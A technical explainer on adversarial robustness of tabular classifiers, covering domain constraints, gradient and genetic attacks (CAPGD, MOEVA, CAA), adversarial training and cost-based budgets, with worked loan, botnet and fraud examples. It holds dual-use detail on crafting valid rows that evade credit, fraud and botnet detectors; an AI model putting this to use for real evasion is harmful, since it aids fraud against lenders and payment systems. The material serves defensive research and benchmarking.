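# Adversarial Training and Robustness Benchmarks for Tabular Deep Learning

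## Tabular data, its constraints and what robustness means

Tabular data is information arranged in rows and columns. Each row describes one case (a loan application, a network connection, a web address, a patient in intensive care), and each column, or feature, holds one property of that case. A tabular classifier learns from past rows with known outcomes and then assigns a class to new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay or default, or whether a site is legitimate or phishing.

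Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately alters a row to cause an error. Researchers first studied it in images, where pixel changes too small for a person to notice can flip a network's decision. Work on tables has stayed more scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviews 53 studies that introduce or apply adversarial attacks on tabular models, in fields such as credit scoring, fraud detection and phishing. It gives the example of a fraud detector that stops flagging a transaction when the amount changes from 100 to 101 euros.

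### A loan application as a row

The credit dataset LCLD shows what a row involves. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, derived it from the public records of Lending Club, an American online lender. It covers about 1.2 million loans, all of which the lender had granted. The classifier must predict, with only what the lender knew at the time of the request, whether the borrower will repay in full or the lender will write the debt off ("charged off", about a fifth of the loans). Researchers treat a predicted charge-off as a rejection, so the attacker is an applicant who would default and wants the model to predict repayment. An invented and much simplified application might read:

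| Feature | Value | Type | What the applicant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 10,000 dollars | numerical | choose it |
| Term | 36 months | numerical, two permitted values | choose 36 or 60 |
| Interest rate | 1% a month | numerical | nothing: the lender sets it |
| Monthly instalment | 332.14 dollars | numerical | nothing directly: it follows from the three rows above |
| Open credit accounts | 6 | numerical, whole number | open or close accounts |
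| All credit accounts on file | 15 | numerical, whole number | add to them |
| Housing | rents | categorical (rents, mortgage, owns) | move house |
| Earlier bankruptcy | no | binary | nothing |

A neural network takes only numbers, so engineers usually replace a categorical feature with one 0-or-1 input per category, which is called one-hot encoding. For example, "rents" becomes 1, 0, 0 in a feature with three categories. In LCLD, this turns 28 features into 47 inputs. Engineers also rescale numerical features, often so that the smallest value becomes 0 and the largest 1, which puts amounts in dollars and months on a comparable scale.

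The right-hand column of the table has no counterpart in images. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort these domain constraints into four types. Immutability fixes the features an attacker cannot touch; in LCLD these are the 19 features under the lender's control. Boundaries give each feature a minimum and a maximum. Type says whether a feature takes continuous, whole-number or categorical values. Relationships tie features to one another, and the instalment is the clearest case. With loan amount L, interest rate R per month and term T in months, the instalment I must equal

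I = L · R · (1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

so nobody can change the amount and leave the instalment alone.

TabularBench, a public benchmark released in 2024 by the Luxembourg group behind both papers, stores these rules alongside the data. According to its *Datasets* page, a separate file lists each column's type, its minimum and maximum accepted values, and a flag for whether the attacker may modify it. The bounds for LCLD are the extremes in the training data, so a loan larger than any in the training set counts as impossible. Users write relationships and other rules in code, for example that open accounts must not exceed total accounts, or that the term must be 36 or 60 months. A rule can also refer to the row's original value, which is how one would express that an attacker can add network connections to botnet traffic but cannot remove any. Phishing data has its own rules, such as that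 a hostname cannot be longer than the web address that contains it.

### The attack in formulas

Let x be a row after scaling, y its correct class and H(x) the class the model predicts. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes with one entry per input. Write Ω for the set of domain constraints, and x + δ ⊨ Ω for "the changed row satisfies all of them". The changed row is a valid adversarial example when three conditions hold together:

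- H(x + δ) ≠ y: the model now gets the class wrong.
- ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε: the change stays within the perturbation budget ε.
- x + δ ⊨ Ω: the changed row could exist.

An evasion attack is any procedure that changes an input at test time to satisfy the first condition. The distance in the second condition is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L2 is the usual choice for tables that mix continuous and binary features.

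Simonetto and colleagues set ε, the limit on the size of an attacker's change, to 0.5 on all their datasets in 2024. In 2021 the group had used 0.2 on LCLD and 4 on the botnet data, so success rates from the two papers are not directly comparable. If every input is scaled from 0 to 1 and loan amounts in the training data run from 1,000 to 41,000 dollars, an attacker who changes only the loan amount can move it by 20,000 dollars under the 0.5 limit. The attacker could not switch the housing category from "rents" to "owns", because that turns one input from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

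*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) instead defines the attack as the smallest perturbation, in L2 distance, that satisfies the constraints and flips the class. This gives a distance for each row, while a fixed budget only shows whether the row is vulnerable at that budget. The two formulations are compatible because a row is vulnerable at budget ε exactly when its smallest valid perturbation is no longer than ε.

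### Why image attacks produce impossible rows

Attacks on images can ignore the third condition because a picture with slightly altered pixels is still a picture. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), finds the direction in which changing each input value raises the model's error, moves the values a small step that way, brings the result back inside the budget if it has gone outside, and repeats. On the loan application above, one step of 0.01 might lower the amount to 9,600 dollars, lengthen the term to 36.24 months and raise the instalment to 347 dollars. The first automatic check would reject this application, because no lender offers that term and a 9,600-dollar loan over 36 months at this rate costs 318.86 dollars a month.

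In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD on 4,000 LCLD loans and 389 botnet connections. It fooled the credit network on 22.2% of the loans and the botnet network on every connection, but none of the altered rows satisfied the constraints. The group then tried to repair the rows with a mathematical solver that looked for the nearest permissible row. On the botnet data, the solver succeeded every time, but the network again classified every repaired row correctly. On LCLD, it found a permissible row for only 2.43% of the loans, and none of those fooled the model either.

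The constraints did not protect the models. In the same experiments, a genetic search found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of the loans and all of the botnet connections. This search breeds many altered copies of a row and selects for misclassification, small distance from the original and constraint satisfaction together. PGD found no valid examples because it is a weak attack on tables, and a tester who used only PGD would have declared two very fragile networks safe.

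A harder problem is that the definition assumes the correct class y stays fixed while the row changes. For images, a tiny budget justifies this assumption because a person still sees the same object. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that on tables the distance measures only numerical closeness. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single feature, but the applicant is now a worse risk and the lender would be right to refuse. Similarly, if an applicant halves the amount requested, the loan may really have become safer and the model's new answer may be correct. Researchers have proposed other measures of how noticeable a change is, but according to Simonetto and colleagues, nobody had checked them against human judgement as of 2024. Published robustness figures therefore measure how stable a model is inside a mathematically defined region, which probably overlaps a good deal with the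 changes made in real fraud but does not match them exactly.

### The models

Most practitioners still try tree ensembles first. A decision tree sorts a row through a series of tests on single features, such as whether the instalment is above 400 dollars. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the rows and features and combines their predictions. XGBoost adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

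In *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attribute the frequent advantage of trees over neural networks mainly to how well trees handle mixed feature types and features that depend on one another. A tree compares each feature only with a threshold, so it can use dollars, months and yes-or-no flags without rescaling. The advantage is often small. Their paper compares XGBoost with five neural networks by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random row of the class of interest above a random row of the other class. XGBoost came first on four of five datasets, by 0.013 on intensive-care survival but by only 0.001 on LCLD, and lost to a neural network on botnet traffic. The comparison included no tabular foundation models. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2025) describe growing interest in deep models for tables and include one such foundation model, TabPFN, among their examples, so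 the trees' lead is less secure than the 2024 figures suggest.

The five networks in that comparison recur throughout this field. TabTransformer uses self-attention to give each categorical feature a numerical representation that depends on the other categories in the row. TabNet chooses which features to use at each of several steps and adds up the results. RLN (regularization learning network) learns how strongly to penalise individual weights, which makes the network very sparse. STG (stochastic gates) puts a random on-off gate on each feature and learns which gates to keep open. VIME first trains on unlabelled rows with some values hidden, learning to predict which values are missing and what they were. It then learns to classify.

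### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit rows and observe the model's outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that rows that fool it also fool the target. Grey-box attackers fall in between. In the threat model of Simonetto and colleagues, the attacker knows the model, its parameters, the features and all the constraints, but can alter only the mutable features and submit only rows that satisfy the constraints.

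This assumption favors the attacker. A real loan applicant does not have the bank's model, and Simonetto and colleagues note in the benchmark paper that lenders often compute further features internally which the applicant never sees. The main reason to defend against the stronger attacker anyway is that a white-box attacker can submit any row a black-box attacker could. A model that withstands all valid changes within the budget therefore withstands them whatever the attacker knows, which is why adversarial training trains the model on the worst changes it can find. Secrecy is also unreliable, since parameters leak and substitute models can come close to the original.

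The inclusion argument holds for attackers but much less reliably for particular algorithms. On the botnet data, the gradient attack CAPGD, which needs white-box access, did not fool any of the five networks on a single additional row. MOEVA, the genetic search described above, uses only the model's output scores. In the 2024 experiments of Simonetto and colleagues, it cut the share of botnet connections caught by TabNet from 96.1% to zero, and by VIME from 95.1% to 40.8%. Access to gradients helps only if the attack can use them, and a tree ensemble has no useful gradients because its output changes in jumps. For this reason, CAA, the attack that TabularBench uses, runs both CAPGD and MOEVA.

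### Measuring the result

A confusion matrix counts examples by their true class and the class the model predicted. The one below applies the published precision and recall of a TabTransformer with standard training on LCLD to 1,000 loans, 200 of which end in a charge-off. Charged-off loans are the critical class, meaning the class an attacker wants the model to misclassify.

| | Predicted charge-off | Predicted repayment |
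|---|---|---|
| Charged off | 140 (true positives, TP) | 60 (false negatives, FN) |
| Repaid | 306 (false positives, FP) | 494 (true negatives, TN) |

Clean accuracy is the share of all unaltered rows that the model gets right: (140 + 494) / 1,000, or 63%. Recall is the share of the critical class that it catches, TP / (TP + FN), here 70%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are justified, TP / (TP + FP), only 31%. The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is 38%: the model would turn away more than a third of the customers who would have repaid. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells:

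MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It runs from −1 to 1 and comes to about 0.26 here, so this is a weak classifier even before anyone attacks it.

A model can have high accuracy and still be useless. On the botnet data, where 0.7% of rows are malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.3% accurate. The adversarially trained TabNet that Simonetto and colleagues report for LCLD predicts repayment for every loan. Its accuracy is 79.9%, higher than the TabTransformer's, but its recall and MCC are zero.

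Robust recall is the share of all critical-class rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker's best attempt. TabularBench attacks only this class and calls the figure robust accuracy. The TabTransformer above has a robust recall of 7.9% under CAA, so it catches about 16 of the 200 bad loans, down from 140 before the attack. Some papers report an attack success rate instead, which often counts only the rows that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the same attack succeeds about 89% of the time.

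Robust recall excludes customers who repay, so a model that rejects everyone scores perfectly, whatever changes are made to a row, even though no bank could use it. One TabNet model in the benchmark paper, trained on attacked and synthetic rows, rejects everyone on LCLD, with a recall of 100% and an MCC of zero.

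## How adversarial training works under domain constraints

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training rows. Those rows include no inputs that someone has altered on purpose, so the network doesn't learn to handle them. In adversarial training, an attack first alters some of the training rows to increase the current network's error as much as possible, and the network then learns to classify the altered rows correctly. Madry and colleagues introduced the usual form of the method for images in 2017. Simonetto and colleagues based the defences in TabularBench on adversarial training because other defences had failed against attackers who knew about them and adapted.

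### The min-max objective

Write θ for the network's weights, h_θ(x) for the class probabilities it gives to row x, and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A network that gives the correct class 70% has a loss of 0.36, and one that gives it 40% has a loss of 0.92. Adversarial training looks for the weights that solve

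min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where Δ(x) is the set of changes that stay within the budget ε and satisfy the constraints Ω. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that makes the network most wrong about this row. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even that worst change does little harm.

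For a neural network, the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so training uses an attack to search for harmful changes and trains on the highest-loss change it finds. The method's weak point is that the attack can miss the worst change. The training loss is then lower than the true worst-case loss, and the network may remain vulnerable to stronger attacks.

### One training step

Take a batch of 256 loans from the training set. The trainer picks 128 of them at random and runs the attack on each, with the weights frozen. Each attacked loan keeps its original label, so a loan that ended in a charge-off still counts as a charge-off after the attack has changed its amount. The trainer then puts the 128 altered loans back with the 128 untouched ones, computes the average loss over the mix, and updates the weights once:

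θ ← θ − λ · (gradient of the average loss with respect to θ)

where λ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. The altered rows have now done their work and the trainer discards them. After the update the network has slightly different weak points, so the next batch needs new attacks. A fixed stock of adversarial examples, made once against the original network, would soon go stale.

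In TabularBench, Simonetto and colleagues attack half the real rows in each training batch and leave the other half unchanged to protect clean accuracy. If a batch also contains synthetic rows, they attack half of those too. They choose the rows at random, which suggests that training also attacks repaid loans, although the benchmark's evaluation attacks only the critical class.

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, describe a coarser loop from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They train an ordinary classifier, sample rows, search for attacks on them and update the classifier. They then attack a separate validation set and repeat the cycle until performance is stable. This kind of stopping rule makes sense because the training loss alone is hard to interpret, since it can rise simply because the attack has found better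 changes.

### Turning rules into penalties

PGD follows a slope, but a rule such as "the term is 36 or 60 months" is either true or false and has no slope. Replacing each rule with a penalty solves this, because the penalty is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives a penalty for every kind of rule in its constraint language. In the table, "abs" is the absolute value and τ is a tiny positive number.

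| Rule | Penalty | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) | 16 open accounts out of 15 in total: 1 |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ) | as above, but equality also counts as a violation |
| a = b | abs(a − b) | an instalment 5 dollars too high: 5 |
| a is one of several values | abs of the gap to the nearest value | a term of 36.24 months: 0.24 |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | sum of the two penalties | the accounts and the term above: 1.24 |
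| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of the two penalties | 0 as soon as one rule holds |

These pieces can also express if-then rules and rules that compare a value with its original. The phishing rule "a web address that contains 'http' must contain a slash" becomes "no 'http', or at least one slash". Under the rule that an attacker cannot remove botnet connections, a flow that started with 40 connections and now has 37 gets a penalty of 3.

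The attack then maximises

J(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − sum of penalties

so a change pays off only if it raises the classification loss by more than it raises the penalties. Some constraints need no penalty. In the 2023 version, Simonetto and colleagues set the gradient to zero for every immutable feature, so the attack never moves it, and clip the other features to their permitted minimum and maximum.

The formula gives all penalties the same weight as the classification loss, so the balance between them depends on the units used to measure constraint violations. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of only 5% has a cross-entropy of about 3. Measured in dollars, a 33-dollar error would add a penalty of 33, and the search would do little except make the row satisfy the constraint. If instalments were instead scaled from 0 to 1 across a range of 1,500 dollars, the same error would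 add only about 0.02 and might have little effect on the search.

### A worked example, and why a repair step is needed

The invented loan application from the previous section was for 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months, with an instalment of 332.14 dollars. Suppose one step of the attack cuts the loan to 9,000 dollars and leaves the instalment unchanged. The formula now gives an instalment of 298.93 dollars, so the penalty is 332.14 − 298.93 = 33.21 dollars.

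The penalty alone will probably not fix this. It pushes the instalment down but also pushes the loan up, which would undo part of what the attack has just gained. And since each step has a finite length, the instalment will almost always land a little above or below the required figure. An inequality such as "open accounts ≤ total accounts" is easier to satisfy because it accepts a range of values.

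The repair step therefore takes each rule of the form "feature = expression", evaluates the expression on the current row and writes the result into the feature. Here, it sets the instalment to 298.93 dollars, and the penalty drops to zero. The 2023 version also rounds whole-number features towards their original value, so 6 open accounts changed to 6.4 become 6 again. Rounding in this direction can never push a feature out of its bounds.

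According to Simonetto and colleagues, repair preserves bounds, types and immutable features, but it does not guarantee the other relations between features. Repair also changes the instalment, which is itself an input, so it can move the row outside the budget. The next iteration brings the row back inside. Because of such conflicts, a row counts as a success only after a final check that it is a valid adversarial example.

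### CAPGD

The first attack to combine PGD with penalties was CPGD (constrained PGD), which the Luxembourg group published in 2021. It shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule, whether or not the search is going well. CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) replaces the schedule and adds momentum. In each iteration k it computes

zₖ₊₁ = Project( xₖ + ηₖ · ∇J(xₖ) )

xₖ₊₁ = Repair( Project( xₖ + α · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α) · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ) )

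The first line takes an ordinary gradient step of size ηₖ, and "Project" then moves any row outside the budget back to the edge of the budget. The second line combines 75% of that step (α = 0.75) with 25% of the previous move, so the search keeps some of its direction when the slope changes abruptly. The search then repairs the result.

The step size starts at 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region, and CAPGD halves it only when progress stalls. It makes this decision at fixed checkpoints, which come at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in a run of ten. It halves the step in either of two cases:

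- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint have increased J.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best value of J has not improved since.

CAPGD searches from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the perturbation budget, because a search that starts from a poor point can get stuck among rows that violate the domain constraints. It returns the best row found, which may not be the last one.

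Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD with each of these parts removed in turn. Removing repair made the attack much weaker on LCLD, where robust recall rose from 6.3% to 30.4% for TabNet and from 2.6% to 17.9% for VIME. It made almost no difference on the phishing and intensive-care data, probably because LCLD has computed features such as the instalment, while the phishing rules are inequalities and if-then statements with nothing to recompute. Removing the adaptive step weakened the attack more widely. For example, TabNet's robust recall on the intensive-care data rose from 10.2% to 42.3%.

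Across four datasets and five networks, CAPGD fooled the models on every row where CPGD or LowProFool, another gradient attack, succeeded, and on 6,597 rows where both failed. But the size of this lead probably has a lot to do with how the group ran CPGD. In the 2024 paper, CPGD leaves the RLN network with a robust recall of 92.8% on phishing data. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues had reported 21.7% for CPGD against an RLN with the same clean recall, 94.4%. The published schedule divides the step size by ten at every iteration, although there are only ten iterations. If each gradient has length 1, the steps add up to about 0.056 out of a budget of 0.5, which would make CPGD look weak because it can hardly move.

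### MOEVA and CAA

MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack), the genetic search from the previous section, does not use gradients. For each altered copy of a row, it tries to lower the probability the model gives to the correct class, the distance from the original row, and the sum of the constraint penalties. It treats these as separate objectives instead of adding them together. The underlying algorithm, R-NSGA-III, keeps candidates that represent different compromises, such as one that fools the model but breaks a rule and another that is valid but still classified correctly. Their offspring may both fool the model and obey the rules. Keeping the objectives separate also means nobody has to decide how many dollars of violation equal one point of loss.

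MOEVA queries the model far more often than CAPGD does. In the published settings, MOEVA keeps a population of 200 and runs for 100 generations with 100 offspring each, which takes about 10,000 model evaluations per row. CAPGD needs about 20 gradient computations, ten from each starting point. Each gradient shows how all the features should change at once, while each evaluation in a genetic search shows only whether one candidate was better or worse.

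CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD on every row the model classifies correctly, then runs MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD fails. The two attacks succeed on partly different rows. In 2024 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 rows and MOEVA alone on 953. The group also tested BF*, a search that divides each numerical feature into 150 bins, but left it out because it added only five rows and took almost three hours on one network, compared with 77 seconds for MOEVA.

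### TRADES, a variant with a dial

The min-max objective trains on the true label of the attacked row and has no explicit setting for how much clean performance to give up. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for images in 2019, splits the objective in two:

min over θ of the average of [ ℓ(h_θ(x), y) + β · max over δ in Δ(x) of KL( h_θ(x) ‖ h_θ(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original row. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's prediction. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The parameter β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

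Suppose a loan ended in a charge-off, and the network gives charge-off a probability of 70% before the attack and 40% after it. The clean loss is 0.36 and the divergence is 0.18. With β = 0, only the clean loss counts, and TRADES is ordinary training. With β = 1, the total is 0.54 and the divergence term accounts for a third of it. With β = 6, the total is 1.46 and the divergence term accounts for three quarters, so the update will mostly push the two predictions closer together.

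The stability term does not depend on the label. If the network wrongly predicts repayment for this loan before the attack, the second term favours the same wrong prediction afterwards, and only the first term corrects it. A network that gives every loan the same score has a stability term of zero, so a very large β favours a useless constant model. This is a danger on unbalanced tables.

TRADES can use the constrained attacks above, changed slightly to maximise the divergence minus the penalties. The attack needs a random start because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the original row, so the gradient there is also zero.

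TabularBench offers little evidence on whether TRADES helps on tables, because it doesn't include TRADES as a separate option. Simonetto (2024), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, counts 14 training methods in the benchmark, which correspond to standard and adversarial training, each with seven choices of data (no synthetic rows, or one of six ways to make them).

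### What the attacks cost inside training

The published timings come from evaluation, where each attack runs once against a trained network. On Simonetto and colleagues' hardware, CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds for each combination of dataset and network, and MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds. Adversarial training repeats the attack for every batch in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the total time difference between the two attacks grows with each repetition.

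Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per row per epoch. Attacking half the rows with ten steps of PGD adds an average of five per row, so an epoch takes roughly six times as much computation. CAPGD uses two starting points, which raises the factor to about eleven. Running MOEVA on half of LCLD's 915,000 training rows, at 10,000 evaluations each, would take about 4.6 billion evaluations per epoch, and the group trained its 2023 networks for up to 150 epochs. An evaluation takes less computation than a gradient because it needs no backward pass, but the total is still far too large to be practical.

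CAA's speed advantage over MOEVA mostly disappears as adversarial training succeeds. In the 2023 timings of Simonetto and colleagues, CAA took 5.5 seconds against an RLN network with standard training on LCLD, while MOEVA alone took 54. Against the adversarially trained version of the same network, CAA took 51.7 seconds and MOEVA 59.5, because CAPGD failed on most rows and nearly all of them went on to the slower MOEVA search. Training with CAA throughout would therefore take longer per epoch as the network became more robust.

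### Which attack trained the TabularBench models

For tabular data with domain constraints, adversarial training appears to use plain PGD with a small perturbation budget, though the evidence is spread across several papers. In the clearest description, from 2023, Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks with ε = 4/255 on adversarial examples that were not required to satisfy the domain constraints. Simonetto and colleagues again name PGD as the training attack in their 2024 paper on CAA.

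Adversarially trained networks without synthetic data have the same robust recall in the benchmark paper as in the CAA paper. On the phishing and botnet data, these figures also match the 2023 ones almost exactly. On phishing, for example, TabTransformer has 56.7% and RLN has 56.2% in both years. The figures for LCLD differ somewhat (RLN has 66.1% in 2023 and 63.0% in 2024), so the group probably retrained at least those networks. The matches make it likely, but not certain, that all the adversarially trained TabularBench models used PGD at 4/255. The library also allows other training attacks, and Simonetto and colleagues show how to fine-tune a TabTransformer with CAA.

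A budget of 4/255 is about 0.016, roughly a thirtieth of the 0.5 allowed in the benchmark. In the earlier example, the test attack could change the loan amount by 20,000 dollars, but the training attack could change it by only about 630. The fraction comes from work on images, where pixel values go up to 255 and the limit usually applies to each pixel separately. If the group also applied it to each input separately, the 47 inputs of LCLD could together move by at most 0.11 in L2 distance, still far below 0.5.

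Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used a much smaller gap, with budgets of 0.3 for the defence and 0.5 for the attack. They reason that an attacker's budget may equal or exceed the defender's. These values apply to the foundation models they hardened, partly by changing the labelled rows supplied as context. They reused the TabularBench networks for comparison, so the 0.3 does not describe how those networks were trained.

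The TabularBench figures are therefore a poor guide to the limits of adversarial training on tabular data. They most likely describe networks that were trained on small changes, many of them impossible in the real world, and then tested against a far stronger attack. Training at the full budget might raise robust recall further, or it might reduce clean accuracy so much that the model would be impractical.

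## Which altered rows to train on

The adversarially trained networks in TabularBench most likely learned from altered rows that broke the domain constraints. Such rows take little compute to generate, but a network trained on them might learn to resist changes nobody can make and remain vulnerable to the ones real attackers use. In the min-max objective, Δ(x) is the set of changes the training attack may try. To define it, the defender has to decide how realistic the altered rows must be, whether to limit the attacker by distance or by money, and how to alter categorical features.

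### Realistic rows or cheap ones

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained models in three fields on either realistic or unrealistic examples, using the same number of each. They then tested all the models against a realistic attack.

The extra time that realistic attacks take varies widely between fields. On botnet traffic, PGD takes 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, a gradient attack that keeps related traffic features consistent with one another, takes 0.95. On Windows malware, PGD takes 0.002 seconds, while AIMED takes 45, or about 22,650 times as long. AIMED edits the program file itself and runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works.

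The table gives the percentage of attacked examples that each model still classified correctly.

| Test data and realistic attack | Standard training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0 | 100 | 100 |
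| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3 | 75.4 to 76.8 | 95.2 |

Results for the text models, which are not tabular, were intermediate. The unrealistic attack misspells words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. Training on misspellings brought an eighth to a third of the improvement that training on synonyms did, and increasing training from 5 to 20 epochs did not close the gap.

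On botnet traffic, training on either PGD or FENCE examples stopped every FENCE attack, even though all the FENCE examples satisfied the constraints and none of the PGD examples did. PGD examples take little compute to generate, and training on them also lowered clean performance less. On Virut, AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 with PGD and to 0.72 with FENCE. However, these results show robustness only to FENCE. Gradient attacks can miss weaknesses that a genetic search finds, as CAPGD did on other botnet networks, and Dyrmishi and colleagues did not try a genetic search here. The Rbot detector was also weak before adversarial training, with an AUC of 0.64.

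On malware, training on unrealistic examples that were quick to generate did not improve detection under attack, even when their number rose from 1,500 to 6,000. The model was a random forest that uses 24,222 features of a program file. Because a random forest has no useful gradients, the researchers ran PGD against a separate neural network and added the resulting examples to the forest's training data. They also tried MOEVA, with and without constraints. All the examples from the constrained version satisfied the written constraints, but a working program with those features might not exist. Training on 1,500 realistic examples from AIMED raised detection under attack from 76.3% to 95.2% and slightly increased clean accuracy.

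#### Why botnets and malware differ

The group used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the attacks move a row. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On the botnet data, the similarity between PGD and FENCE was between 0.88 and 0.97. Both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a network that learns not to rely on this feature resists both attacks. On malware, the similarity between the unrealistic attacks and AIMED was only 0.39. MOEVA changed little besides byte frequencies, whereas AIMED also changed many features that describe which system functions a program imports.

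The attacks also differed in the size of their changes. The group divided the length of each change by the distance to the nearest example that the model correctly classified as benign. This ratio averaged about 0.02 for the unrealistic malware attacks and 42 for AIMED. The published table lists a standard deviation of 629 for MOEVA and 0 for AIMED. These two entries were probably swapped, because a standard deviation of 629 is impossible with a mean of 0.02 over 1,500 examples. A few extreme files may therefore account for much of AIMED's average.

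The direction of the changes probably matters more than their size. On Neris, FENCE moved rows four times as far as PGD, and PGD training still worked. But this explanation rests on three fields, and the tests differ in other ways. The botnet networks trained on new attacks throughout, while the forest trained once on a fixed set of examples, most of them made against other models or with small changes. Still, the forest learned well from AIMED examples under the same procedure, so the procedure alone cannot explain the failure.

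The strength of the attack also matters, because rows that satisfy the constraints can still do little to make the network more robust if they come from a weak attack. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues retrained their LCLD network on valid adversarial examples from either CPGD or MOEVA, made from the same original loans. MOEVA's success rate against the network fell from 97.5% to 94.9% after retraining on CPGD examples, and to 85.2% after retraining on MOEVA examples.

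Realistic rows are easier to produce in fraud detection, where engineers compute many features from raw transaction data. Melo and colleagues let the attack alter only the raw fields, then update the computed features to match. Some of these features summarise a customer's history and take a long time to recompute, so the researchers train auxiliary models to estimate how an attack would change them. The altered rows are then less realistic when those estimates are inaccurate.

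### A budget in money

Distance is a poor measure of what an attacker can afford. With one-hot encoding, every switch of category has the same length, √2, whether it means registering a new email address or obtaining a new payment card. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the distance limit in the min-max objective with a limit on cost, so the budget ε becomes an amount of money. For a numerical feature, the cost is a price per unit, which can differ between raising and lowering the value. For a categorical feature, it is

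(price of the cheapest switch) · ½ · (sum of absolute changes in the one-hot inputs)

For a complete switch, the changes add up to 2, so the formula gives the full cost. PGD can also make partial switches, which no attacker could, but the set it searches includes every real change within the cost limit. The rest is standard PGD training, except that each projection brings the row back within that limit.

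One of their datasets, IEEE-CIS, holds about 600,000 financial transactions, some of them fraudulent. Based on darknet prices, the group set the cost of changing the device type at 10 cents, the email domain at 20 cents and the payment card type at 20 dollars. With a budget of 10 dollars, a fraudster can change the device and the email domain but not the card. The training attack, however, can make half of the card switch for 10 dollars by moving the card type's encoding from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5).

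A fixed budget still treats a 15-dollar fraud and a 2,000-dollar fraud alike. The group's second objective therefore gives each row its own limit:

ε(x) = max(0, gain from a successful attack − profit the attacker insists on)

For IEEE-CIS, the gain is the transaction amount. If the attacker requires a profit of 20 dollars, a 500-dollar transaction has a budget of 480 dollars. A 15-dollar transaction has no budget and receives ordinary training, so adversarial training concentrates on the rows where fraud is profitable.

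#### What the change of budget achieved

Kireev and colleagues trained TabNet models this way and tested them with a search that makes one real change at a time. They also gave a simple baseline for judging any defence, which is a model trained and tested with every feature the attacker can change set to zero. The attacker can't affect this model's predictions, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it gives better clean accuracy than the baseline.

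| Dataset | All features | Changeable features set to zero | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot (bot accounts) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS (payment fraud) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit (loan default) | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On TwitterBot, removing the features lowers performance by 0.2 percentage points, so the group did not use adversarial training there. Anyone with tabular data should probably run this check before trying adversarial training.

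On the other two datasets, training with a fixed budget protected the model from fixed-budget attackers unless they spent more than the defender had assumed. A model trained against a 10-dollar budget still lost heavily to an attacker with 1,000 dollars. Fixed-budget training did much worse against an attacker who weighs cost against gain. On IEEE-CIS, training against a 30-dollar budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was better. On HomeCredit, fixed-budget training helped little, and one model trained against a 4,000-dollar budget let the attacker profit more than the undefended model did.

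Training with a separate budget for each row helped against both kinds of attacker. On HomeCredit, even a model trained against attackers who require a million dollars of profit cut the attack success rate by 40% without losing accuracy. Row-specific budgets are therefore the better default when the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants.

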